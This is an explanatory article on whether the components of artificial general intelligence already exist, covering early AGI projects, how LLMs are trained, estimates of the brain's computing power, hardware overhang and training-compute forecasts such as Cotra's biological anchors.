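# Whether the building blocks of artificial general intelligence already exist, and what stands in the way of a first prototype

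## What counts as AGI, a prototype and a building block

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, the range of cognitive tasks that people can. The founders of AI research in the 1950s wanted to build such a machine. This proved far harder than they expected, so most later researchers worked on one problem at a time, such as chess, speech recognition or medical diagnosis, an approach now called narrow AI. AGI became a central aim of the field again with large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a single LLM can draft a contract, translate a poem and repair a computer program.

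Researchers disagree about how well a system must perform to count as AGI, how much help it may have, and what "general" means. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last revised in February 2026, distinguishes several meanings of the word. Some people mean that the system can solve every problem people can solve, and others that it can solve every computable problem. In a weaker sense, which fits Wang's own project, the system only has to be able to try any problem it can represent.

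### The component argument and its rival

How far off a first AGI is depends on what its builders still lack. On one view they lack nothing that matters:

1. A first AGI needs computing hardware, the capacity to manufacture and power that hardware, a theory of how to produce intelligence, software that puts the theory into effect, and data to train it on.
2. Each of these five things already exists.
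3. Therefore only assembly remains.

Each of the five is a building block, meaning a component that a first working system needs. The rival view accepts that most of them exist, including plenty of chips, factories, programmers and text, but holds that the field still has no sound theory of what to build with them. Voss and Jovanović (2023) take this view of mainstream research in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*. Their short answer is that no project has yet combined the right theory with enough money, and they read ChatGPT's success as a sign that hardware may not be a major bottleneck.

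The two camps therefore disagree about the binding constraint, which is the only shortage whose removal would bring the first AGI sooner. If a laboratory doubled its chips and its AGI arrived no sooner, chips were not the binding constraint. Real cases are less clear-cut, because the building blocks can partly substitute for one another. A laboratory with more computing power can use a less efficient algorithm and search through more candidate designs, so it does not need as good a theory.

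The component argument also assumes, without saying so in its short form, that the list of blocks is complete, that there is enough of each block, and that the blocks fit together. For hardware, how much is enough depends on how much computing a mind requires, which researchers usually estimate from the brain. Wang describes a "hybrid" path to AGI, in which builders develop individual functions with different techniques and connect them afterwards, and he says the main difficulty is making those techniques compatible. A laboratory may have a good planner, a good memory system and a good language program but be unable to get them to exchange information.

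### A prototype and a useful product

A prototype is a first working system that shows general intelligence at all, however slow, costly or unreliable. The aircraft that Orville and Wilbur Wright flew in December 1903 was a prototype. Its longest flight lasted 59 seconds, and a gust of wind wrecked it the same day. It had no commercial use, but it showed that a powered machine could take off, stay in the air and be controlled by its pilot. An AI system that filled a warehouse with computers and took a week to do an hour's office work could likewise show that a machine can have general intelligence. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) similarly note in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* that an AI can be general without being highly sophisticated.

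One commenter in an online forum wrote that AI was approaching a "Wright stage", at which an inventor has all the equipment to hand and can put together a working prototype. At the time, a graphics processor delivered about two billion operations per second for each dollar of its price. The commenter admitted that nobody had a practical theory of AGI. Theorem provers and expert systems worked on small problems but did not scale. Statistical methods such as neural networks scaled well but, in the commenter's view, could not represent complex objects and relations, and nobody knew how to combine the two approaches. Another participant thought the comparison came decades late, because AI's Wright brothers had worked in the 1950s and large companies were already making money from their invention.

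The history of flight does not clearly favour either camp. Petrol engines, bicycle chains and spruce were all on sale in 1903. But the Wrights had also built a wind tunnel to measure the lift of wings, because they distrusted the published figures, and worked out how to control an aircraft around all three axes. Nine days before their first powered flight, Samuel Langley's machine fell into the Potomac River, although he had government money and an engine about four times as powerful as theirs.

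### The early AGI projects

Attempts to assemble an AGI began well before LLMs. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had written four academic books on a theory of mind, started the company Webmind with five co-founders and had its first seed money by early 1998. In his theory, the mind is a self-organising system of small agents that recognise patterns in one another and create new agents. The company planned to fund itself by selling a program to predict financial markets from the news. Goertzel (2001), in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, recalls that the predictor sold slowly and that real machine intelligence took longer than he had projected, largely because of ordinary software engineering problems. Before founding the company, he had also failed to turn his ideas into a rigorous mathematical theory. Webmind closed on April 2, 2001. This case is awkward for the component argument,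 because Webmind spent its money on assembly even though its founder believed he had the design.

The name AGI dates from the following year. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book of designs for broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel says the replacement came from Shane Legg, a former employee of his, and adds that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, so the small community around the book had a direct link to the large-scale work that followed. About 40 researchers met at a first AGI workshop in 2006, a yearly conference began in 2008, and the AGI Society lists its 2026 meeting as the 19th.

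Peter Voss, a software entrepreneur, made the most explicit early claim that the parts were ready. His chapter *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), in the same book, held that existing hardware and software were adequate for practical AGI, given the right design, and described a prototype that his company, Adaptive A.I., was building. The prototype had virtual sensors and controls, called "probes", and a central store of patterns. It recorded sensor input as lists of feature values, each with a tolerance that set how close a new pattern had to be to match. It merged nearly identical patterns, deleted those that proved unimportant, and linked those that occurred together. Voss reported that it ran on one ordinary PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 megabytes of memory, and processed several complex patterns per second against more than a million stored features.

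Voss aimed first at the learning ability of an animal or a young child, and left language and formal logic for later. He proposed three tests in simulated two-dimensional worlds: watching a building for abnormal events, naming objects through a movable eye, and exploring a maze full of helpful and harmful objects. Other programs had already done all of these things, but his would have to learn them without task-specific programming. He conceded that a human-level version would need very substantial storage and processing, so his claim about hardware covers only the prototype. He explained why so few people were trying with what he called a caricature: 80% of AI researchers reject the idea of general intelligence, 80% of the rest think a human-level machine is impossible or remote, 80% of those remaining work on narrow projects, and 80% of the last group have a poor conceptual framework, which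 leaves about one researcher in 600.

According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Adaptive A.I. finished its first engine in 2008, and a sister company, Smart Action, sold the technology for automating call centres. This commercial work displaced the research, and Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI* quotes Voss as saying, "Our AGI research was essentially halted." He founded a successor company to resume the research, produced a new prototype around 2019, and then went back to commercial work, for which his team wrote many rules by hand. Voss and Jovanović call this pattern the "Narrow AI trap", in which developers under pressure for quick results use their own intelligence to solve the task and leave the system no better at learning.

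In *The Secret is Out*, the latest account, Voss says that his company returned to pure AGI work in late 2024 with a team of 12, and that its system has reached roughly the language and reasoning of a child of three or four. He sees no fundamental theoretical obstacle and says that about 50 more people could finish the job in 18 to 24 months. This is the purest current version of the component argument, with labour as the only shortage. The evidence is the founder's word, and he gives no test scores. Voss also held in 2002 that the technology was adequate, but he has spent long periods on commercial work, so the years since have not fully tested the design.

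Goertzel's next project, Novamente, led to OpenCog, an open-source framework for building AGI, and then to a redesign called Hyperon. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) reports that he thought it fairly likely that Hyperon could reach human-level AGI in five to seven years with reasonable funding, which would mean 2025 to 2027. In a later interview, *dr ben goertzel vs liron shapira*, Shapira gives Goertzel's date as 2029. Other teams continued to work from quite different theories. Cyc, begun by Douglas Lenat, stores common-sense facts that people write out in a formal language; Soar models the mind as a fixed architecture of memories and rules; Wang's NARS reasons from experience with insufficient knowledge and computing time. Wang still counted all of them as very active in 2026.

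Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 active AGI projects in 37 countries in 2020. DeepMind and OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, were among the four largest, and the largest had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. It is therefore hard to judge the small projects' theories by their modest results. Their supporters can fairly say that nobody has funded them at scale. Critics can reply that a correct and nearly complete theory should have produced something striking even on a small budget, and the projects' researchers have not answered this objection.

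### How a large language model is trained and run

The approach that did attract the money starts from a neural network, a very large formula whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program then looks up the actual next token and calculates an error, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token. The error is 0 if *p* was 1, and about 1.39 if *p* was one quarter. The program works out which small change to each parameter would lower the error, makes the changes, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns grammar and facts without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict the next token. After pre-training,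 the network can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human judges or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

A finished model runs in a loop. The network takes in the user's request and computes probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, until the answer is complete. Many recent models first produce long intermediate working, which takes more computing and often improves the result. The model can use only what training has left in its parameters and the text in its context window, the limited span of tokens it can take in at once. A harness, the software around the model, can add documents to that window, carry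 out web searches or run code that the model specifies, and save notes between steps. None of this changes the parameters, which in ordinary use stay fixed after training.

### Three standards for a first prototype

People who argue over whether a prototype exists often have different tests in mind. The easiest to apply is broad competence, which requires a system to handle a wide range of cognitive tasks at some minimum level, however it came to do so. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of this type in 2023. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes the scale as running from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". A system reaches the "Emerging" level if it at least equals an unskilled person on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The proposal does not specify which tasks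 to use or how many a system must handle to count as general. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in the same article that a machine that scores as well as a person on a bar exam may still be unable to do what that person could do, because the test does not distinguish flexible ability from repetition of training data.

A second standard is whether the system can do most paid cognitive work. It follows OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A job is a harder test than an exam because it includes finding out what the task is, noticing mistakes and carrying on for weeks without supervision. However, the charter describes a finished product, and a prototype in the Wrights' sense would only have to be able to do the work, even at a loss.

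Voss's standard is human-like learning of new tasks. Voss wrote that the mark of general intelligence is the ability to acquire and improve knowledge and skills, and to apply them appropriately, however much a system already knows or can do. A system could meet this standard while knowing very little, as a small child does. Voss and Jovanović therefore expect early AGI systems to do very badly on existing benchmarks, so a prototype that passes this test might fail the other two.

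Whether ChatGPT as it stood in 2023 counts as AGI depends on the standard. The DeepMind researchers placed it at the "Emerging" level of AGI, which requires only modest broad competence. But suppose an office tried to train it like a new clerk. On Monday a colleague explains the firm's unusual filing rules, and the model applies them correctly for the rest of the conversation. On Tuesday, in a new conversation, it no longer has the rules, because they were stored only in the first conversation's context window. A human clerk would remember them and be quicker at the work by Friday. ChatGPT therefore failed a standard that requires lasting learning. It also fell short of a standard based on paid work, because most jobs depend on such learning.

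A defender of the model can answer that it did learn the rules on Monday, and that a harness could save them in a file and supply them again on Tuesday. In September 2026, when some people declared that AGI had arrived, one point of disagreement was whether this counts as learning or as looking something up.

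## Computing power needed to run a human-level mind

Computing hardware is the easiest of the five building blocks to measure. Chip makers state a processor's speed in FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. A floating point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers. Estimating how many FLOP/s a human-level AI would need is much harder. Most estimates start from the human brain because it is the one system everybody agrees has human-level intelligence.

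### What the brain can and cannot prove

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, attempted a detailed estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) and summarized it in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. He compares the problem to working out how many bricks are needed to bridge a river when the builder knows of only one other bridge there. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer, and the builder can't learn how many fewer by counting the bricks in the old one. If the old bridge is steel, the builder first has to work out how many bricks it is equivalent to, and that question has no single right answer.

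Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks. He does not claim that the brain itself performs that many.

The minimum computing power for a human-level mind could be much lower than the brain suggests. People once thought that chess drew on all of a player's intelligence. Drawing on a remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) estimates that a neural network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play superhuman chess, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion connections between its nerve cells. Nobody knows whether a similarly small network could do scientific research.

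The first AGI may also need more computing power than the brain. The brain's computing power is enough for an equally efficient program, but the first working program may be much less efficient.

### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's machinery closely enough to do its tasks. Neurons, or nerve cells, send brief electrical pulses called spikes. Each spike travels along a branching fibre to the neuron's synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it makes those neurons more or less likely to send spikes of their own. Whatever else happens inside a cell affects the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out most of the chemistry.

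The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons (a one followed by 11 zeros) and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith thinks that a neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, which is less than many earlier estimates assumed. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes then arrive at synapses every second. In a simple model, each arrival adds the strength of that synapse to a running total in the receiving neuron, which costs about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP in case the real process is more complicated. The two ends of his range are:

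- 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The model also has to compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which again totals 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. The upper figure is enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the electric currents through a cell's membrane. He expects many computational neuroscientists to consider this much detail unnecessary.

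The estimate also includes learning and the brain's remaining forms of signalling. Learning changes the strength of synapses and occasionally adds or removes them. How much computation it requires is a significant source of uncertainty, but several plausible models of learning fit within the same range, partly because some of the processes involved are slow. The remaining forms of signalling involve slower chemical messengers, cells other than neurons, and local electric fields, among others. Carlsmith accepts that these may matter to how well the brain works, but he doubts that they add much to an estimate that already covers spikes and learning, because they tend to be slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes.

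The requirement could exceed 10¹⁷ if the exact timing of spikes carries information that a coarse model would lose, if the branches of a neuron do a lot of calculation of their own, or if the brain has more synapses or busier neurons than Carlsmith assumes. It could fall below 10¹³ if a model can treat a whole group of neurons as one unit, since neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work. Engineers may also find more efficient designs than evolution did, because they can start again from scratch and aren't limited to slow cells that fit inside a skull. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower number stronger, though he notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that anything less would fail.

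### Estimates from vision, energy and communication

Another approach, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, estimates the computing power needed to match a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, then scales that up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), he estimates that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10⁹, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the whole brain would need 10¹⁴ instructions per second. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the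 other uncertainties. Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead and, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, got 10¹³.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would reach the necessary power in the 2020s. This was a good forecast. Carlsmith notes that by 2020, a V100 graphics processor that cost about $10,000 could perform up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

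But the retina does more than Moravec's calculation assumes, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different levels of light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, which implies 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence for a higher figure, because nobody has shown that doing the retina's job requires networks that large, and because the retina is more specialised than the rest of the brain and less able to change with experience.

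Carlsmith also makes an estimate from the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An efficient neural network uses about 10⁹ FLOP to classify one image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. His middle case assumes that the visual cortex contains 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons and uses 1% of its capacity for this kind of task, and that fully human-level recognition would need 100 times as much computation as the network uses. These assumptions give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith describes some of the inputs as "very made-up", and the result agrees with the mechanistic range partly because he had freedom in choosing them.

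Carlsmith's limit method uses the brain's energy supply. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so even an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform only about 7 × 10²¹ standard FLOP/s. This is not a strict upper bound, because the brain may not work through such operations, and a machine can in theory compute while erasing very few bits. Still, several of the experts he consulted were confident that the real requirement is far lower.

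The communication method, which Carlsmith mentions only briefly, compares how fast information moves around inside brains and computers. Christiano loosely estimates that the brain is at or below the level of a V100, which implies 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts, a research group, counted each spike that crosses a synapse as one step through a network, then converted steps to FLOP/s using the ratio between the two in eight supercomputers. The result was 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

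Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. Both estimates are personal judgements. He talked to more than 30 experts, but warns that the way he found them may have favoured people who lean towards low estimates, and that neuroscientists have not reached a consensus on the question.

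### Whether one graphics card is enough

Byrnes uses the same calculation but gets a lower estimate. He thinks that 10¹⁴ is a much better figure for the number of synapses than 10¹⁵, that the typical firing rate is closer to 0.1 spikes per second than 1, and that 1 FLOP per spike is plenty. These changes bring the total down to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He then argues that nobody would need to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, a programmer who understood how the brain learns could write the same procedure directly for a silicon chip. Byrnes guesses that this might reduce the computation needed by another factor of 100, but he doesn't justify that number.

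He therefore regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes gives a 75% probability that one gaming PC with this card could run an AGI at human speed and with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate applies to an AGI that researchers have already spent about three years making more efficient, not to a first prototype. His main reason for doubt is that researchers may miss a principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with brute force.

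The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus at the time was much higher, at 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a human-level system five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes suspects that some forecasters were picturing a much larger version of the LLMs of the day, whereas he expects a von Neumann-level AGI to need important new ideas.

A computer also has to store what the mind knows. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, which makes 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. Byrnes estimates the stored knowledge itself and gets about 10 gigabytes, ten thousand times less:

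1. At least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, mainly holds knowledge that an LLM also has, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip.
2. GPT-3, OpenAI's LLM of 2020, would probably fit into 100 gigabytes after compression, and it holds perhaps 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person.
3. That tenth of the cortex therefore holds about 1 gigabyte, and the whole cortex about 10.

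As a check, Byrnes calculates that a person who permanently stored 100 bits per second for 25 years would also end up with 10 gigabytes. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He kept his 75% figure, but an RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so a mind near the new limit would not fit on the card without further compression.

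### Objections to the low estimates

Jacob Cannell, who also writes on brains and AI hardware, objected in the comments on Byrnes's essay that graphics cards are badly suited to brain-like networks. The cards reach their advertised speed only when they multiply large, full grids of numbers. Most pairs of neurons have no connection, so a card simulating the brain's wiring as a full grid spends most of its time multiplying by zero. Cannell thinks this raises the computing power needed from 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to about 10¹⁷.

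His other objection concerns memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers from its memory. An RTX 4090 can do about 10¹⁴ operations a second but can fetch only about 10¹² bytes a second. A company with many users can fetch each number once and use it for all of them. A single mind can't spread each fetch across users in this way, and Cannell estimates that it would need about one byte for every operation, or 100 cards' worth of bandwidth.

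Byrnes replies that the card could read 10 gigabytes of knowledge 100 times a second, which he thinks is enough, especially since people seem to use only a small part of their memory at any moment. Cannell answers that this confuses the amount of information with the size of the circuit. Engineers can compress a network, but the compressed network generally needs extra computation each time it runs. The two did not settle their disagreement, which matters a lot for whether AGI could run on a home computer. It hardly matters for a well-funded laboratory, which could easily buy 100 gaming cards.

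Detailed models of neurons would raise the figure much further. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network to reproduce the behaviour of one realistically simulated neuron. Carlsmith says a model of this kind could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons, 10,000 times his own most generous allowance.

This shows that faithful imitation may take a great deal of computing power, but not that a mind needs it. The history of game consoles suggests that rougher imitation can take far less. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. Byrnes recounts that one programmer's attempt at a perfect software copy struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times as fast, while rougher copies that played the same games had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. But neuroscientists mostly do not know which features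 of a neuron matter to thought, as software engineers knew which features of the console mattered to the games, so they cannot rule out the high figure.

Carlsmith's estimates assume that a sufficiently powerful computer could, by some means, do any cognitive task that the brain can. They do not require that the brain itself computes in this sense, which some people doubt because it has no processor and performs no floating point arithmetic. The physicist Roger Penrose rejects Carlsmith's assumption, arguing that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can reproduce. If he is right, no number of FLOP/s is enough. None of Carlsmith's four methods tests the assumption. The wide range of work that LLMs now do on ordinary chips is evidence for it, but does not prove that the range has no limit.

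### Brains compared with current chips

NVIDIA now ships its Rubin data-centre chip in racks of 72. The company advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, but that figure applies to very coarse 4-bit numbers and assumes the chip can skip many zeros. Without skipping zeros, Rubin performs 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and 4 × 10¹⁵ with the more precise 16-bit numbers.

For a large cluster, the best data come from the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, as the largest by computing power, equal to 1,475,000 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts one H100 as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA's specifications list twice that, 3.958 × 10¹⁵, again because the company's figure assumes skipped zeros. Colossus 2 therefore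 has a peak of about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

| FLOP/s needed for one mind | Rubin chips per mind, 8-bit | Rubin chips per mind, 16-bit | Minds on Colossus 2, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.9 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 6 | 25 | 29,000 |
| 10²¹ | 57,000 | 250,000 | 3 |

These are peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach. The size of Colossus 2 is also uncertain. An Epoch AI timeline of record data centres projected only 1.1 million H100-equivalents for it in July 2026, which would still be enough for two minds at 10²¹. The site serves several companies, so nobody has all of it free for one experiment.

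Memory affects the hardware estimate more than any of this. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes, so it could hold Byrnes's 100 gigabytes and read all of it about 190 times a second. At Moravec's figure of 100 terabytes, one mind would fill the memory of about 350 chips, or five racks, although a small fraction of one chip could do its arithmetic. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich reported that his brain simulation would have needed even more, 10,000 terabytes, to store its connection strengths. He did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

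### The hardware overhang

Researchers speak of a hardware overhang when enough computing power to run an AGI exists before anyone has the software. In an essay, the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, asked early on whether the missing discovery might arrive in "a world where the processing power to run a human is cheap and plentiful". People worry about an overhang because software is easy to copy. Once one laboratory had a working program, that laboratory and anyone else who obtained a copy could immediately run it on chips they already owned.

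By Moravec's and Byrnes's estimates, and by Carlsmith's best guess, the overhang already exists and is very large. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, January 2026) reports the world's total stock of AI chips, which could run about 30 million human-level minds at full speed if each needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per mind, it could run about 300,000, which is still a substantial overhang. At 10²¹, it could run only about 30, and no single site on Epoch AI's timeline had enough computing power for even one until March 2026. If the requirement is higher still, or if Penrose is right, there is no overhang.

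A prototype need not think at human speed, so it can run on less hardware than these figures suggest. Even if a mind needs 10²¹ FLOP/s to think at human speed, five Rubin racks could do an hour of its thinking in a little under a week, if they had enough memory and ran near their peak. The claim that a laboratory already has the hardware to run a prototype is therefore well supported. It fails only if the brain's methods need far more computation than most estimates allow, if the first program is far less efficient than the brain, or if no computer can do what a brain does.

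The estimates above describe how much computing power would be enough to run the right program, but having that power does not provide the program. Carlsmith does not conclude that human-level AI will come soon, even if his best guesses are right. When a $10,000 processor reached Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴, around 2020, no human-level program was ready to run on it. Moravec had believed in the 1990s that computer power set the pace of AI, and he was partly right, since AI did improve quickly as chips became cheaper. Laboratories used much of the extra power for training, which takes far more computing than running the finished system.

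## Training runs, chip production and electricity

Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into producing a model, so it is an amount, whereas the FLOP/s of a chip or a brain are a rate. For an LLM, developers estimate it with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running the finished network takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Training takes three times as much per token because the program also calculates a correction to every parameter.

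### A human lifetime compared with a training run

People also have to learn before they can do skilled work, and Carlsmith's best guess for the brain gives a rough idea of how much computation this takes. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Outside estimates put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that of xAI's Grok 4 (2025) at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a human lifetime of computation comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP, so GPT-4 took about 20 lifetimes and Grok 4 about 500. These ratios depend heavily on the estimate of the brain's computation. If the brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to about 10²⁶ FLOP and Grok 4 took about five.

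Byrnes finds an even larger contrast between humans and AI when he compares training with use. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimates that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had estimated the same ratio for AI at "several hundred million". Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the difference.

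Current training methods may be wasteful. If so, what is missing is theory, because a laboratory with a learning algorithm as good as the brain's would need very little hardware. A single rack of 72 Rubin chips, running at a fifth of its peak 8-bit speed, would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 46 days. Some of the extra computation in current training is useful, since an LLM learns far more facts than any person knows, but a prototype would not need most of those facts.

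The other possibility is that the lifetime sum leaves out training that evolution did. A newborn's brain already has a layout and learning rules that evolution selected over hundreds of millions of years. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, so it cannot pass on much factual knowledge. It can still pass on a good design for a learner, and even a short design may take a very long search to find. Byrnes accepts that human intelligence depends on some inherited fine-tuning, but thinks a small team of programmers could find the necessary settings by trial and error.

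Byrnes also reports the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that a brain of human size could keep benefiting from learning for millions of years. Early humans died of other causes long before that, so the ability to learn for so long gave them no evolutionary advantage. On this account, a laboratory that trains a network for hundreds of lifetimes is using capacity that people never live long enough to use. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap, partly because people's skills tend to level off.

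### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around this uncertainty in a 2020 draft report, which she discusses in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). She estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she used six hypotheses about the compute required, which she called biological anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation that one human brain performs while it matures. The evolution anchor is the computation that all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. The other four start from the size of the genome or the speed of the brain and estimate how much training a comparable neural network would need.

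Centre Sécurité IA, a French AI safety organisation, gives Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor as about 10²⁸ FLOP. This is higher than the plain lifetime sum because, as the organisation notes, the things people build are generally less efficient than their counterparts in nature. Even with this allowance, Cotra gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴¹ FLOP and proposes an upper bound of 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ instead, while Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the anchor as 10⁴⁵. Some critics consider 10⁴¹ too low because it counts the animals' neurons but not their environment, which a simulation of evolution would also have to compute.

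The table shows how long each amount of computation would take on Colossus 2, the largest cluster in Epoch AI's ranking, if one project used the whole cluster and achieved 20% of its peak 8-bit speed.

| Training compute | FLOP | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lifetime sum | 10²⁴ | 30 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10 days |
| Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor | 10²⁸ | 200 days |
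| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 5.5 trillion years |

No foreseeable supply of chips could provide the compute in the last row. But building an AGI would take that much only if its designers had to repeat evolution's search, which was undirected and mostly produced animals without general intelligence. Engineers can copy what already works and drop a bad design within hours.

Cotra's forecast put AGI around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten, looking back in 2026, attributes the late date mainly to her estimate of growth in "effective compute", the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. She expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year. John Crox later checked her model and a successor to it, using Epoch AI's data, and found growth of 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

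Most of the error came from algorithms. Cotra had expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one paper about image classifiers, and had warned readers that she spent less time on this part than on any other. With the corrected numbers, the successor model gives 2030. That date depends on the measured rate of algorithmic progress, which later experiments have called into question.

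### Chips, memory, power and text in late 2026

A shortage of chips or electricity that is harmless to building a prototype can still seriously hinder the search for a design or the running of a popular product. A prototype needs one successful training run. A laboratory still looking for the right design needs hundreds of trial runs, and a product with hundreds of millions of users needs chips that run day and night.

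Colossus 2 could train a model of Grok 4's size in ten days, so the world has enough chips for one prototype unless that prototype needs far more computation than Cotra's lifetime anchor estimates. But even if the site did nothing else, it could complete only about 36 such runs in a year, which is not many for researchers who want to compare designs at full size.

Very large clusters also need specialists, who are scarce. Lockwood (2026) writes in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that many failures in these clusters are new and undocumented, so automation cannot deal with them. Specialists have to watch the hardware and software around the clock, and the chips cost money whether or not they are working.

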